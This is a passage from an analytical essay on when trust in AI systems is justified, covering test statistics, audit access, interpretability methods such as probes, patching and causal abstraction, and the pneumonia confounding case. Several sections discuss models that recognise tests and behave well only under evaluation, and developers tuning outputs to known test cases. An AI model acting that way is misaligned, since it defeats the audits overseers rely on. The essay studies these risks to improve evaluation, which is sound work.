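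These seem like large concessions, because people often worry most about AI systems when data are scarce and the contract is vague. For example, "cause no serious harm" is hard to write as a computable measure. Shen replies that people should work harder at stating what they want. This is good advice for a bank, but less useful to someone judging a general-purpose assistant.

### The argument from medicine

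Many useful treatments in the history of medicine had no known explanation, and some explanations led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because the accepted theory of how the disease spreads implied that this would prevent it from coming back. Trials later found that less drastic operations worked as well. A record of results would have guided surgeons better than this persuasive account of the mechanism did.

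*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies a version of this view to medical AI. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis if evidence from outside the algorithm shows that it is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculations.

They also argue that explanations cannot justify trust. Suppose program A diagnoses skin cancer, and a second program P produces a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered to A. The heat map may be appealing, but the doctor needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and P is as opaque as A. Making P transparent would raise the same question again.

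This regress is less serious than it looks. A reliabilist should allow P to earn trust the same way A does, by being right about things people can check, such as whether covering the highlighted area changes the diagnosis. A readable model avoids the regress because it doesn't need a second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma argue that justified belief in a diagnosis is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, because the doctor still has to work out what would be desirable for the patient. They therefore do not conclude that doctors should simply follow a reliable algorithm. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between believing and acting. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

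Some writers have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer interpretable medical AI at the cost of accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against that charge. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This seems sensible, since a doctor who reviews each recommendation may catch errors that an autonomous system would act on.

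Afroogh and colleagues want to replace post-hoc explanation with verification. Qualified experts would follow agreed protocols to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify how well it performs, without having to make claims about its internals. Afroogh and colleagues still want researchers to study how models work, but they oppose offering users approximate explanations as a reason for trust. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disputes this last point, arguing that even an approximation can improve a doctor's understanding of how a system behaves.

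Verification works best when the correct answer is known soon. A biopsy can confirm a suspected tumour within days, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The comparison with drugs is also limited. Old trials of aspirin are still informative because neither aspirin nor the human body has changed much since, but a company can replace its model overnight, and earlier tests may not apply to the new one.

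### What a good record has to assume

Jacovi and Miller distinguish *intrinsic* trust, which is based on evidence about a system's reasoning, from *extrinsic* trust, which is based on evidence about its behaviour. In their analogy, a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and Miller accept that both kinds of trust can be warranted, so they agree with Shen that people sometimes don't need an account of the mechanism.

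They list three sources of extrinsic trust: expert opinion, data from actual use, and test sets. Data from actual use are the most realistic, but nobody controls which cases turn up. A test set is less realistic, but the bank can design one for a particular contract, for instance to compare how well the model does for applicants of different races.

Jacovi and Miller treat good behaviour as a symptom of trustworthiness, which good reasoning helps to produce. A symptom is only good evidence if other causes are unlikely to produce it, so Jacovi and Miller require an evaluation that a model can pass only if it is able to keep the contract. This means assuming that future cases will resemble the tested ones, that the test data are labelled correctly, and that the measure of success captures what people want from the system.

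Shen's claim that level 2 is sufficient is plausible when these assumptions hold, but the number of tests still limits what we can conclude from a record without failures.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the bank tests its opaque model on 3,000 applicants, drawn independently and at random from the people it will serve, and finds no serious errors. If the model fails on a share p of all applicants, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 for p = 0.001 and lower for any higher p. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that its model fails on at most about 0.1% of applicants. More generally, n tests without a serious error bound the failure rate at about 3/n with the same confidence.

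"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean. The probability in Shen's formula is different because it also depends on what people believed beforehand. The two agree if the bank started out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, in which case the bank's score for the contract "fails on fewer than one applicant in 1,000" would be about 95%. The same evidence would give a score of only 0.3% for the contract "fails on fewer than one in a million".

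Suppose that the model has a fault that one input in a million triggers. The chance that 3,000 tests include such an input is 1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰, which is also about 0.3%, so the tests would almost certainly miss the fault. Someone who thought beforehand that the model was 50% likely to have this fault should still think it 49.9% likely after seeing 3,000 clean results.

| Failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests reveal a failure | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
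|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | About 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | About 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | About 3 million | 10 |

How much this matters depends on how much harm each failure does. A bank can probably tolerate ten wrongful refusals in ten million applications, especially if it lets people appeal. A hospital would be less willing to accept ten fatal doses. It could run three million tests, but an expert who spent one minute judging each answer would need about 25 working years to finish.

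### When the tests differ from real use

The 0.1% bound applies only to the population the bank sampled. Suppose the model makes a serious error on 5% of applicants who have just lost their jobs. In a boom, one applicant in 1,000 is in this position, so the overall error rate is one in 20,000, and 3,000 tests have an 86% chance of revealing no serious errors. In a recession, one applicant in ten may have just lost a job. The error rate is then one in 200, or 0.5%, five times the bound, even though the model hasn't changed and the calculation was correct for the boom.

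Shen describes the same mistake in early medical models. Developers trained and tested a model on one hospital's data and concluded that it would do well at another, though their evidence was only about the first hospital.

A system that behaves differently when it detects a test is worse, because its bad behaviour need not be rare. Suppose a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test and badly the rest of the time. It will pass all 3,000 tests, but those results put no limit on its failure rate in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. AI companies have measured language models recognising tests, so the worry applies to AI as well.

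*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit and presents as an advantage that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true if the auditor's inputs are the same as those in practice. If the same input always gives the same output, as Shen assumes, a model can recognise a test only from something in its input, so testers can prevent this by making test inputs indistinguishable from real ones. The bank could do this by mixing invented applicants with real ones. It is much harder with an AI agent that spends hours reading files and browsing the web, because its input includes everything it comes across.

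Better behavioural tests can still help. Measurements on the road, rather than an inspection of the software, first exposed the problem with Volkswagen's cars.

### What looking inside adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about an opaque system. They want auditors to have *white-box access*, which lets them inspect the model's weights and activations and retrain it, and *outside-the-box access* to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

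Part of their argument is that white-box access gives auditors better ways to find failures. Auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to steer towards an input that makes the model fail. The odds of 0.3% apply only to random tests, so a guided search may find a one-in-a-million fault much sooner. Casper and colleagues add that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, began as attacks that researchers had built using an open model. Auditors can also train a model briefly on new examples to see whether harmful abilities that its developer had tried to remove come back.

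None of these techniques requires understanding the mechanism. An auditor can follow the calculated changes until the model fails, or retrain the model, without knowing what any of its neurons do. This part of the argument is a reason not to rely on queries alone, but it doesn't show that trust needs an explanation.

Shen also disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Shen's level 2 includes the access that a model's developers usually have, and his certificates can draw on the model's design and training data. Casper and colleagues would count much of this as outside-the-box access. An auditor who can only send queries has considerably less access than this.

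Casper and colleagues do give one example in which interpretability itself helps. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. By querying the model, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't seem to pander. They suggest checking whether a classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could, this would be stronger evidence that the model reliably avoids this kind of pandering.

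The logic is sound, because a model can't respond to information it hasn't kept. But one classifier's failure doesn't show that every classifier would fail. A capable model will probably keep track of the user's politics, since this helps it make sense of the conversation. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor learns only that the information is there, not that the model uses it, as Joshi and colleagues argued about refusals.

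When a model is readable, knowing its mechanism can fully make up for the limits of testing. Anyone who reads the income rule can prove that it will never refuse a person who earns 30,000 or more, however rare her circumstances and whether or not someone is testing the rule. Casper and colleagues hope that thoroughly understanding larger networks will also provide evidence that some failures do not exist, but they call scaling up such analysis an open challenge. Researchers currently support their explanations of large networks with experiments on a limited number of inputs, and those experiments could easily miss a trigger that 3,000 tests also miss.

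Partial knowledge of the mechanism can still help with a model that recognises tests. If researchers find activations that seem to represent "this is a test", they can overwrite them and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, they have found a problem that ordinary tests would have missed. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because the model may also represent "this is a test" in other activations.

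Even complete knowledge of the mechanism is not enough to tell whether a model will still be accurate under distribution shift. The bank can work out what its income rule will do in a recession, but not whether people who earn 30,000 will still repay their loans, because that depends on the economy, which the rule does not describe.

So justified trust does not always require an account of the mechanism. The bank can do without one if it can tolerate one error in 1,000, its tests resemble real use, and it keeps checking as conditions change. The argument for needing one is much stronger when a single rare failure would be a disaster, or when nobody can make the tests realistic. If no reliable explanation is available in such a case, restricting what the system may do would be better than trusting it because of its record.

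### Whether some trust has to come before explanation

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that people will sometimes have to trust AI because explanations can fail even under ideal conditions. The paper uses "explanation" to mean giving someone reasons to accept a claim, which need not involve describing a mechanism.

In their model, an explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener. To explain something new, she tries one concept after another until she reaches a shared one she can build on. If all her concepts connect to one another, the expected number of attempts is N / (K + 1). With 300 concepts, she needs ten attempts on average if 29 are shared and 100 if only two are.

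Each attempt at an explanation takes time, and neither person knows how much they have in common. A failed attempt suggests that it may be less than they thought. If they start by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success. After one failure it falls to one in three, and after two failures to one in four. If the time spent on each attempt is worth 30% as much as a successful explanation, they should give up after the second failure, even though both are still honest and willing and the third attempt might have worked.

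For a given overlap, the search also takes longer when the explainer knows more. Truong and colleagues infer that an AI system's expertise makes it both more valuable and harder to explain.

The result shows less than the title suggests. It shows that a particular listener may reasonably stop asking for an explanation, but she can still reject the system's advice, rely on someone else who has understood it, or look at the system's record. Truong and colleagues recommend that developers build verifiable records in specific fields, and they note that people trust calculators because calculators are consistently right. Trust without explanation may be inevitable, but that trust can still rest on evidence.

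Their model also assumes that the listener accepts any chain of connections the explainer shows her, which would be unwise with a language model. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who have come to trust a system this way may stop asking it for explanations.

Trust may have to come first in another sense, because someone who accepts an explanation she can't check is trusting whoever, or whatever, produced it. Shen considers this a drawback of interpretability, since people who doubted the model now also have to ask whether they can trust the explanation.

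### Trusting a model and trusting the organisation that runs it

A loan applicant usually can't run the bank's model at will and may not know it exists. On Shen's ladder she is at level 0 or 1, so his argument that level 2 is sufficient gives her little reason to trust the model. Most of what she knows about it comes from the bank.

Shen calls this a problem of *human-AI-human trust* and divides it into three parts: the bank's trust in the model, the applicant's trust in the model, and the applicant's trust in the bank. The first two can differ because the bank may have seen good evidence that the model is fair, while the applicant has seen none. Even if they agree about the model, the applicant may distrust what the bank will do with it. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons, where one country can be confident that another's weapons work as advertised without trusting how it will use them.

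Some authors think that trust in AI can be trust in the people behind it. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on the diagnosis of rare diseases, uses Starke and colleagues' idea of *indirect trust*, which rests on the people who develop and regulate a system. But its interviewees pointed out that users also need to trust a tool's performance. They were right, since an honest bank can run a bad model without knowing it. Indirect trust is justified only if the developers and regulators are competent as well as honest, and have checked the system.

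An explanation of the model isn't enough to establish whether the bank deserves trust either. Auditors who fully understand the model they were given would still need to know that the bank uses that model and has not changed it since. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They argue that records of how a developer built and tested a system make it easier to hold the developer accountable.

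Other industries have ways to give outsiders access without leaking secrets. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Arrangements like these give outsiders evidence that does not depend on the organisation's word. People inside Volkswagen knew how its software worked, but that did not help the regulators and drivers who relied on the test results.

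## What causal tests on a network's internals can prove

An auditor who can read a user's politics from a language model's activations still doesn't know whether the model uses that information. To find out, she has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Most mechanistic explanations of large networks rest on these experiments, so the trust those explanations justify depends on what the experiments can prove.

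### Information that a network does not use

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network on which a probe works perfectly and still misleads. The network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and has three internal units:

- Unit 1 holds x + y.
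- Unit 2 holds x + y + z.
- Unit 3 holds z.

The output copies unit 2 and does not depend on units 1 and 3. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers from unit 1 without error, and the third number from unit 3. But writing any other number into unit 1 would leave the output at 6, so the probe's success does not show that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

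Probes on real language models have similar problems. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that read parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, with over 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang then gave words random labels and found that similar probes could learn those too, so a probe can score well by memorising. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model's performance depended on it.

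### Removing, patching and steering

*Removal*, or ablation, sets chosen activations to zero or another uninformative value. *Activation patching* copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, at a strength the researcher can vary.

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To use patching, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", saves some activations from the fifth layer, and copies them into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", those activations affect which city the model names. Copying the entire layer would prove very little, because the later layers receive no other input and would have to answer "Rome". The result is more informative when she copies fewer activations.

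Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that matter. Another adding network might keep two copies of x + y and output z plus the larger copy. On (1, 2, 3), both copies hold 3. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 6, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would think that neither did anything. Yet raising either copy to 9 changes the output to 12, so either copy is sufficient to change the answer even though neither is necessary for the normal one.

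So a successful patch doesn't prove that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, as Joshi and colleagues warned about refusals. Researchers can partly address this by patching in both directions. They copy activations from a good run into a spoiled one to see whether this restores the right answer, and from the spoiled run into the good one to see whether this destroys it.

Steering has a different weakness. If adding a pattern makes a model refuse more requests, the researcher has found a way to control refusals, but the model may not use that pattern when it refuses on its own. The pattern may also mix several concepts, so that steering a model towards politeness makes it more inclined to agree with false statements. With any intervention, some effects can come from the procedure itself, such as from how strongly the researcher applied it.

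### Which claims each method supports

The table follows Joshi and colleagues, who classify the common methods by Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that people can read these features more easily than neurons.

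| Method | Level | What a success supports | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | One can read the property from these activations | That the model uses the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Association | A few features at a time are enough to rebuild the activations | That no other set of features would do as well |
| Removal or patching | Intervention | Changing these activations changes the behaviour on the tested inputs | That no other part could do the same, or that the effect holds elsewhere |
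| Steering | Intervention | Adding this pattern shifts the behaviour | That the model itself represents the concept this way |

None of the methods in the table reaches the counterfactual level. Joshi and colleagues hold that a claim about a particular run, such as "this prompt would have led to a refusal if these activations had been different", requires a structural causal model that specifies what stays fixed, and that patching alone does not supply such a model.

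Someone who has a network's weights, the prompt and any random draws can repeat the run with one activation changed and see exactly what the change would have done. Geiger and colleagues observed in 2021 that neural networks are closed systems, so hidden causes, the usual obstacle to causal inference, do not arise. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, a claim about concepts, such as "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", leaves open which activations to change and to what values, and different choices may give different answers.

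Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers describe their results, using 186 claims from 50 papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. This figure is rough because language models classified the claims, and a check of 43 of them against the original papers led to corrections in 16%. They also accept that researchers may use a word like "encodes" out of habit, without intending a causal claim.

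### A test of how a network adds

Interventions are more informative when a researcher has said beforehand what each one should do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general theory of how to test such predictions. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm H as an explanation of a network L. She assigns each variable in H its own group of neurons, leaves the remaining neurons out, and supplies a translation τ from the neurons' activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. H is a *causal abstraction* of L if

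τ(L[i]) = H[ω(i)]

for every intervention i in an agreed set. L[i] is the state of the network after the intervention, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. So she can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm, and the answer has to be the same.

Suppose that her hypothesis is that a network adding three numbers first computes the sum of the first two at some location, and then adds the third. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues tests this with an *interchange intervention*:

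1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at the location. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the location with the saved activations.

The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so the network passes the test if it outputs 12. The network in which unit 1 did nothing would fail, because its output would stay at 6. The researcher doesn't need to specify how the network encodes 9, because she copies the activations as they are.

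One passed test is consistent with several explanations, especially with these numbers. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so copying the sum of *any* two of them raises the output by 6. A second input such as (4, 6, 9) would distinguish between the explanations.

| What the location holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
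|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| First number + second number | 12 | 13 |
| First number + third number | 12 | 15 |
| Second number + third number | 12 | 16 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 19 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival hypotheses about how GPT-2 small, a language model, sums three numbers between 1 and 10. The tests score several hypotheses at each layer: that the model still holds the numbers separately, that it has added a particular pair, or that it has added all three. The paper compares them because a hypothesis may be only partly faithful to what the model does.

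### Grading an explanation

The usual grade is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If each input consists of three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs to test. For the hypothesis that a given location holds the sum of the first two digits, the three adding networks score as follows:

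| Network | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Adds the first two digits at the location, then adds the third | 100% |
| Keeps two copies of the sum and uses the larger (overwriting one copy) | 53% |
| Holds the sum at the location but never uses it | 7% |

The last network passes 7% of the tests by luck, when the first two digits happen to have the same sum in both inputs. If the output were "yes" or "no", it could pass half the tests by luck, so a score means little unless we know what a false explanation would score.

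An average score also doesn't show where the failures are. An explanation that passes 99% of tests may fail on the unusual inputs people worry about. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention an alternative measure that takes the largest error instead of the average, which would be more useful for a system where one bad failure is a disaster. Because the accuracy score compares only outputs, an explanation can also include invented steps that never affect the output and still get 100%.

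In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a harder task than addition: judging how two sentences relate, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The sentences came from templates, and a known algorithm with 14 intermediate steps gave the right answers, so the researchers could look for each step in 11 layers of a BERT model. BERT answered 88% of the cases correctly, and the tests showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. An older type of network answered 46% correctly, and the tests found no such structure in it.

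This is decent evidence that the method can tell two networks apart. But the training data also included answers for the intermediate phrases, and without them BERT's accuracy fell to about 55%. The structure that the tests found may therefore come in large part from training on those answers. Networks trained without them may have a less clear internal structure.

A real network may also store a single quantity across many neurons, none of which means anything alone. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with *distributed alignment search*. The method rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, and rotates everything back. Training adjusts the rotation so that as many tests as possible pass. The researcher is therefore fitting the explanation to the tests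 as well as testing it.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations and check each one. Their main example computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps, including:

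- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas always give the same answer but take different steps to reach it. We can't tell from a network's outputs which one it uses, and researchers hoped to find out by looking inside.

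The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical steps that fit together, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with only two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange tests would give a perfect score. They found 159 such places in total, including some for each algorithm.

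Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

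In these numbers, the same algorithm placed in different units counts as different explanations, which may not matter to people who only want to know which algorithm the network runs. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so an explanation can fail few distinct tests. A language model faces far more varied inputs, which might rule out many more explanations.

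Méloux and colleagues also tried one larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones. They could list the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. The problem grew with size in the networks where people could count, so anyone who thinks it disappears in larger ones has to explain that growth. Nobody has made a full count for a language model.

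### When the translation does the computing

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, *any* algorithm for a task passes every interchange test on *any* network that does the task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

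- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

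The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough translation can identify both inputs in an interchange test and compute the algorithm's answer. It can then set the activations to values that produce that answer. In that case, the test shows only that the translation can run the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models text such as "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave a ticket to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The candidate algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible, non-linear translation, the algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. The researchers measured this on examples they had not used to fit the translation,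 so the usual precaution against overfitting would not have caught the problem.

However, proving that a translation exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. On a simpler task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first input and then does everything else in one step. It scored around 50% under every kind of translation they used, which they attributed to the translation still not being powerful enough. So flexible translations can make false explanations look perfect, but they don't always do so.

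### An explanation that fits only the tested cases

An explanation can be wrong even when the translation is very simple. Suppose a bank's form asks applicants whether they have a job and whether they have a pension plan. The bank's model copies the job answer into an internal unit and approves the loan if that unit contains a yes. A researcher believes the unit contains the pension answer. Every applicant in her tests has both or neither, so the tests can't show that she is wrong.

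| Job | Pension | Unit overwritten with | Model's decision | Researcher's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | – | Approve | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | – | Approve | Refuse |

The first four rows cover every tested type of applicant and the interventions that change the unit. The false explanation matches all four, so it is a valid causal abstraction for those applicants under one natural way of writing out the definition. It fails for applicants who have a job and no pension.

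Restricting the explanation to cases where the two answers are the same would prevent the false prediction. But the explanation would still be wrong about the applicants it covers, who got their loans because of their jobs.

No set of tests can guarantee anything about other inputs, because for any explanation and any limited set of inputs, someone could design a network that follows the explanation on those inputs and departs from it on the next one. The bank's model, however, follows one simple rule on every input, and the researcher has misidentified that rule.

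She could have found her mistake by filling in a form with "yes" for the job and "no" for the pension, even if no real applicant would submit one. Her interventions changed the internal unit but never separated the two inputs. With two questions, it's easy to see which combination is missing. But a language model's inputs have many properties that occur together in the test data, and researchers can only separate the ones they think of.

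### How researchers respond to the problem

One response is to restrict the translations. Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations gave much more sensible results than flexible ones. In their largest language model, the score under a linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task, and was close to perfect only at the end of training. A high score is much better evidence when it depends on training than when random weights could also produce it.

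But there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear ways, which linear translations may be too weak to find, and there is no principle for deciding how much more flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years ago and never settled it. A sensible precaution is to repeat every test on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. This doesn't resolve the dilemma, but it would have exposed the perfect scores on random weights.

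Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out an explanation, and then to check them. One method they describe learns features from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the underlying properties. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Researchers who know this in advance can at least work out what data to collect.

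Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have to account for every part of the network, give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out, and pass several independent kinds of test. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. More criteria would surely eliminate some explanations, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

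They also consider the more relaxed view that several incompatible explanations are fine as long as they let us predict and control the network. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a version of this view for interpretability in 2025, proposing to judge methods by how well they do on practical tasks that stand in for the real goal.

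This is close to the right standard for trust, because the loan officer needs to know what the model will do, and explanations that all predict correctly can't disagree about that. The difficulty is with untested cases. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed under distribution shift. Similarly, the false explanation of the bank's model worked for predicting and controlling all its decisions until someone without a pension applied.

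### What a passed test adds to trust

The same statistics apply to interchange tests as to behavioural ones, so if an explanation passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is again about 0.1%. This assumes that the researcher fitted the explanation on other data, and that a false explanation could have failed the tests. Large input sets also make thorough testing harder, because each test uses a pair of inputs and a million inputs give a trillion pairs.

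The result directly shows only whether the explanation is accurate, so an accurate explanation of a terrible lending rule would pass every test. To justify trusting the model, the bank needs evidence that the network follows a certain algorithm and an argument that the algorithm does what people rely on it to do. The argument can sometimes be a proof that covers every possible input. Even then, the evidence is only as good as the tests, so trust in the model is justified only for what the tests cover.

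The network that adds the first two digits and then the third has a location that holds the first sum. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so if that location can't represent anything higher and stays at 18 for larger sums, all million tests still pass. The algorithm is obviously a correct way to add, but on (12, 7, 3) it gives 22, while the network outputs 18 + 3 = 21.

Running the network on all 1,000 inputs would have been enough to establish that it adds digits correctly. The million tests show where the network stores the partial sum and what depends on it. An engineer could use this knowledge to monitor or repair the network. It also suggests what to test next, such as how large the partial sum can get. For a language model, which nobody can run on every input, such hints are probably more useful than the score.

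Interventions are better at revealing a flaw than at ruling one out. Suppose a bank uses a probe to find activations in its network that predict an applicant's district. It replaces them with activations from an applicant in another district, and 40 out of 1,000 decisions change. Those 40 decisions depend on the activations. The bank still has to check whether the same activations also encode income, which correlates with district, but it already has good reason to withhold trust. If no decisions change, the bank learns much less, because the network may also store the district elsewhere.

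## What causal models of the world add to reliable and fair decisions

When a bank overwrites the activations that encode an applicant's district and 40 decisions change, it learns something about what causes its model's outputs. But no experiment on the network can show whether living in that district makes people default, because that is a fact about the world. To lend well, or to advise the people it refuses, the bank needs to know about both what causes the model's outputs and what causes people to default.

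*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare AI, describes how doctors could confuse the causes of a model's output with causal relationships in the patient. Suppose a model flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, and an explanation tool identifies low blood pressure as the largest contributor to the prediction. The doctor may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, although the tool only identified a feature that the model used. In another example, a model correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous, and a tool that tests what causes a classification found that the model had relied on the eyeball. No doctor would think that the eyeball caused the tumour, but the mistake about blood pressure is plausible and therefore more dangerous.

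### The pneumonia case

As a graduate student in the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit the others to hospital. As Caruana (2017) recounts in *Transparent ML*, a neural network was the most accurate method the team compared. But another method, which learns readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk.

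As in Lipton's example, the reason was that doctors treated asthmatics more aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The team decided the network was not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to pneumonia with a more accurate kind of readable model, the one that Lipton describes. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can inspect each contribution. The researchers found that chest pain and heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the same patterns. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart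 disease.

Testing the model on more records would not have exposed the fault. Suppose the true death rates were as follows (the figures are invented):

| Patients | Die under usual care | Would die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 15% |

A model that predicts 5% and 11% is exactly right about new patients at the same hospitals, because doctors there still give asthmatics intensive care. It would pass a test on a million more records. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would send asthmatics home first, without the intensive care that lowers their risk.

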